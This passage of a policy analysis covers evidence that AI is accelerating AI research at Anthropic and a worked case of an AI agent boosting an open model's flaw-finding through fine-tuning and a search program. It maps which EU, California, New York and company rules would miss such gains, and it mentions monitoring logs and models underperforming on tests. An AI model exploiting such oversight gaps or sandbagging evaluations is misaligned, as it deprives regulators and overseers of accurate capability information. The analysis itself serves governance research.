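METR then examined the question with access to unpublished Anthropic data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be above or below a threshold of 2.

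Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, but that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July 15. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) looks at METR's report and concludes that the threshold has been crossed.

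Anthropic gave different answers in two documents on consecutive days in November. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, says that Anthropic does not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, the company told investors in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about the direction of the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejects the card's assessment because METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9.

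The wording "observe or expect" allowed Anthropic to act before the evidence was complete. That is sensible, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic admits in the prospectus that it has previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. The drawback is that outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative and doesn't say in the prospectus which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

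Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to look for problems. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't commit to following them if other companies don't. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a separate policy proposal on the speed of research.

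### One case under every rule

Suppose a company with five employees asks an AI agent to make an open model better at finding security flaws in software. The model's developer trained it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The agent fine-tunes it for ten hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, the same allowance as in PostTrainBench. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the fine-tuning uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The agent then writes a search program that has the model propose thousands of possible flaws, tests each one and follows up the most promising. In a trial, the original model finds 4% of the flaws, the fine-tuned model finds 6%, and the fine-tuned model with the search program finds 60%.

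The EU's compute presumption already covers the original model, so its developer has to assess the risks, but it did so before the search program existed. The five-person company would count as a provider under the one-third rule only if its fine-tuning had taken 10²⁵ operations, about 700,000 times what it took. The search program adds nothing to the total because it uses computing power only when it runs.

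The Commission could still decide that capabilities have changed significantly. Its evidence would be tests from before and after the modification, and it would probably get that evidence only after release. The company could reply that the model itself improved only from 4% to 6%. The rest of the gain comes from a separate program, and the Act distinguishes a model from the larger system that contains it. Designation might fit better because Annex XIII mentions the tools a model can use, but the Commission would have to show that the result is comparable to the most advanced general-purpose models, and one strong ability may not be enough to show that.

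California's SB 53 doesn't cover the resulting model, whose total is still 3 × 10²⁵ operations because the fine-tuning adds less than one part in two million. If the original model had been above 10²⁶, its descendant would be too, but the five-person company still wouldn't be a frontier developer, which SB 53 defines as someone who has used or intends to use that much computing power. New York takes the same approach from January. Even its old distillation clause wouldn't have covered this case, because the agent didn't train on a frontier model's outputs and spent tens of dollars rather than $5 million.

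New York might first get evidence about a modified model from a report of a serious incident. If the original was a frontier model, its developer might have to file that report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's signing memo, which allows the developer to describe the limits of what it knows about a model that an unaffiliated party has modified.

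The project would probably not trigger the company policies either. Even if the agent runs on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, one successful project is far from replacing a research team, and an outsider's improved open model doesn't affect the pace of progress that these companies measure. If an Anthropic employee had run the same project at work, the company might notice it in its planned logs while the agent was still building the system. The finished system could also fall under the company's safety tests.

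| Rule | Would it notice? | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule | No | – | Computing power used for the modification |
| EU "significant change" test | Possibly | Probably after release | Tests before and after |
| EU designation | Possibly, if the result rivals the most advanced models | Probably after release | Benchmarks, autonomy, tools, users |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No | – | Total training compute, developer's own compute and revenue |
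| Companies' AI research thresholds | No | – | Research ability of their own models, pace of progress |
| Anthropic's planned logs | Only if built inside Anthropic | During the building | Records of AI development |

### The case for and against counting compute

Compute thresholds are still useful despite this case, mainly because a developer knows how much computing power it plans to use before training starts, when there is no model to test. The number is also hard to dispute. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, called the similar 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models fairly straightforward for companies to assess. A model can't lower its compute total by underperforming, and the total doesn't depend on how well testers draw out the model's abilities.

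Compute is also related to strength. In Jones's experiments with Hex, players' strength rose steadily with more training. In the worked case, most of the fine-tuned model's general ability comes from the original model, which did exceed the EU threshold.

The relation is much weaker between models of different kinds or from different years. Anthropic's example of normal progress includes algorithms becoming three times as efficient. If that happened every year, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today with a ninth as many two years later, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵. A few weeks after that, the number needed would fall below the EU's threshold too. California partly addresses this by having its Department of Technology recommend changes to the law's scope every year, although the legislature has to adopt them, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

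When AIs build models, size and cost may become even less reliable guides to capability. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model, with only high-level human input, trained a scientific model that was 100 times smaller than one recently published in *Science* and outperformed it. This compares model size in one specialized field, not total computing power, but a threshold based on size or cost would miss a model like this.

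Thresholds can also cover too many models. The Stack cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above the 10²³-operation threshold, many of which are presumably harmless. Lowering a threshold makes this worse. To cover the fine-tuning in the worked case, a legislature would need a threshold near 10¹⁹ operations, which anyone can reach overnight on one rented processor. That threshold would still not cover the search program, which accounts for most of the improvement and requires no training.
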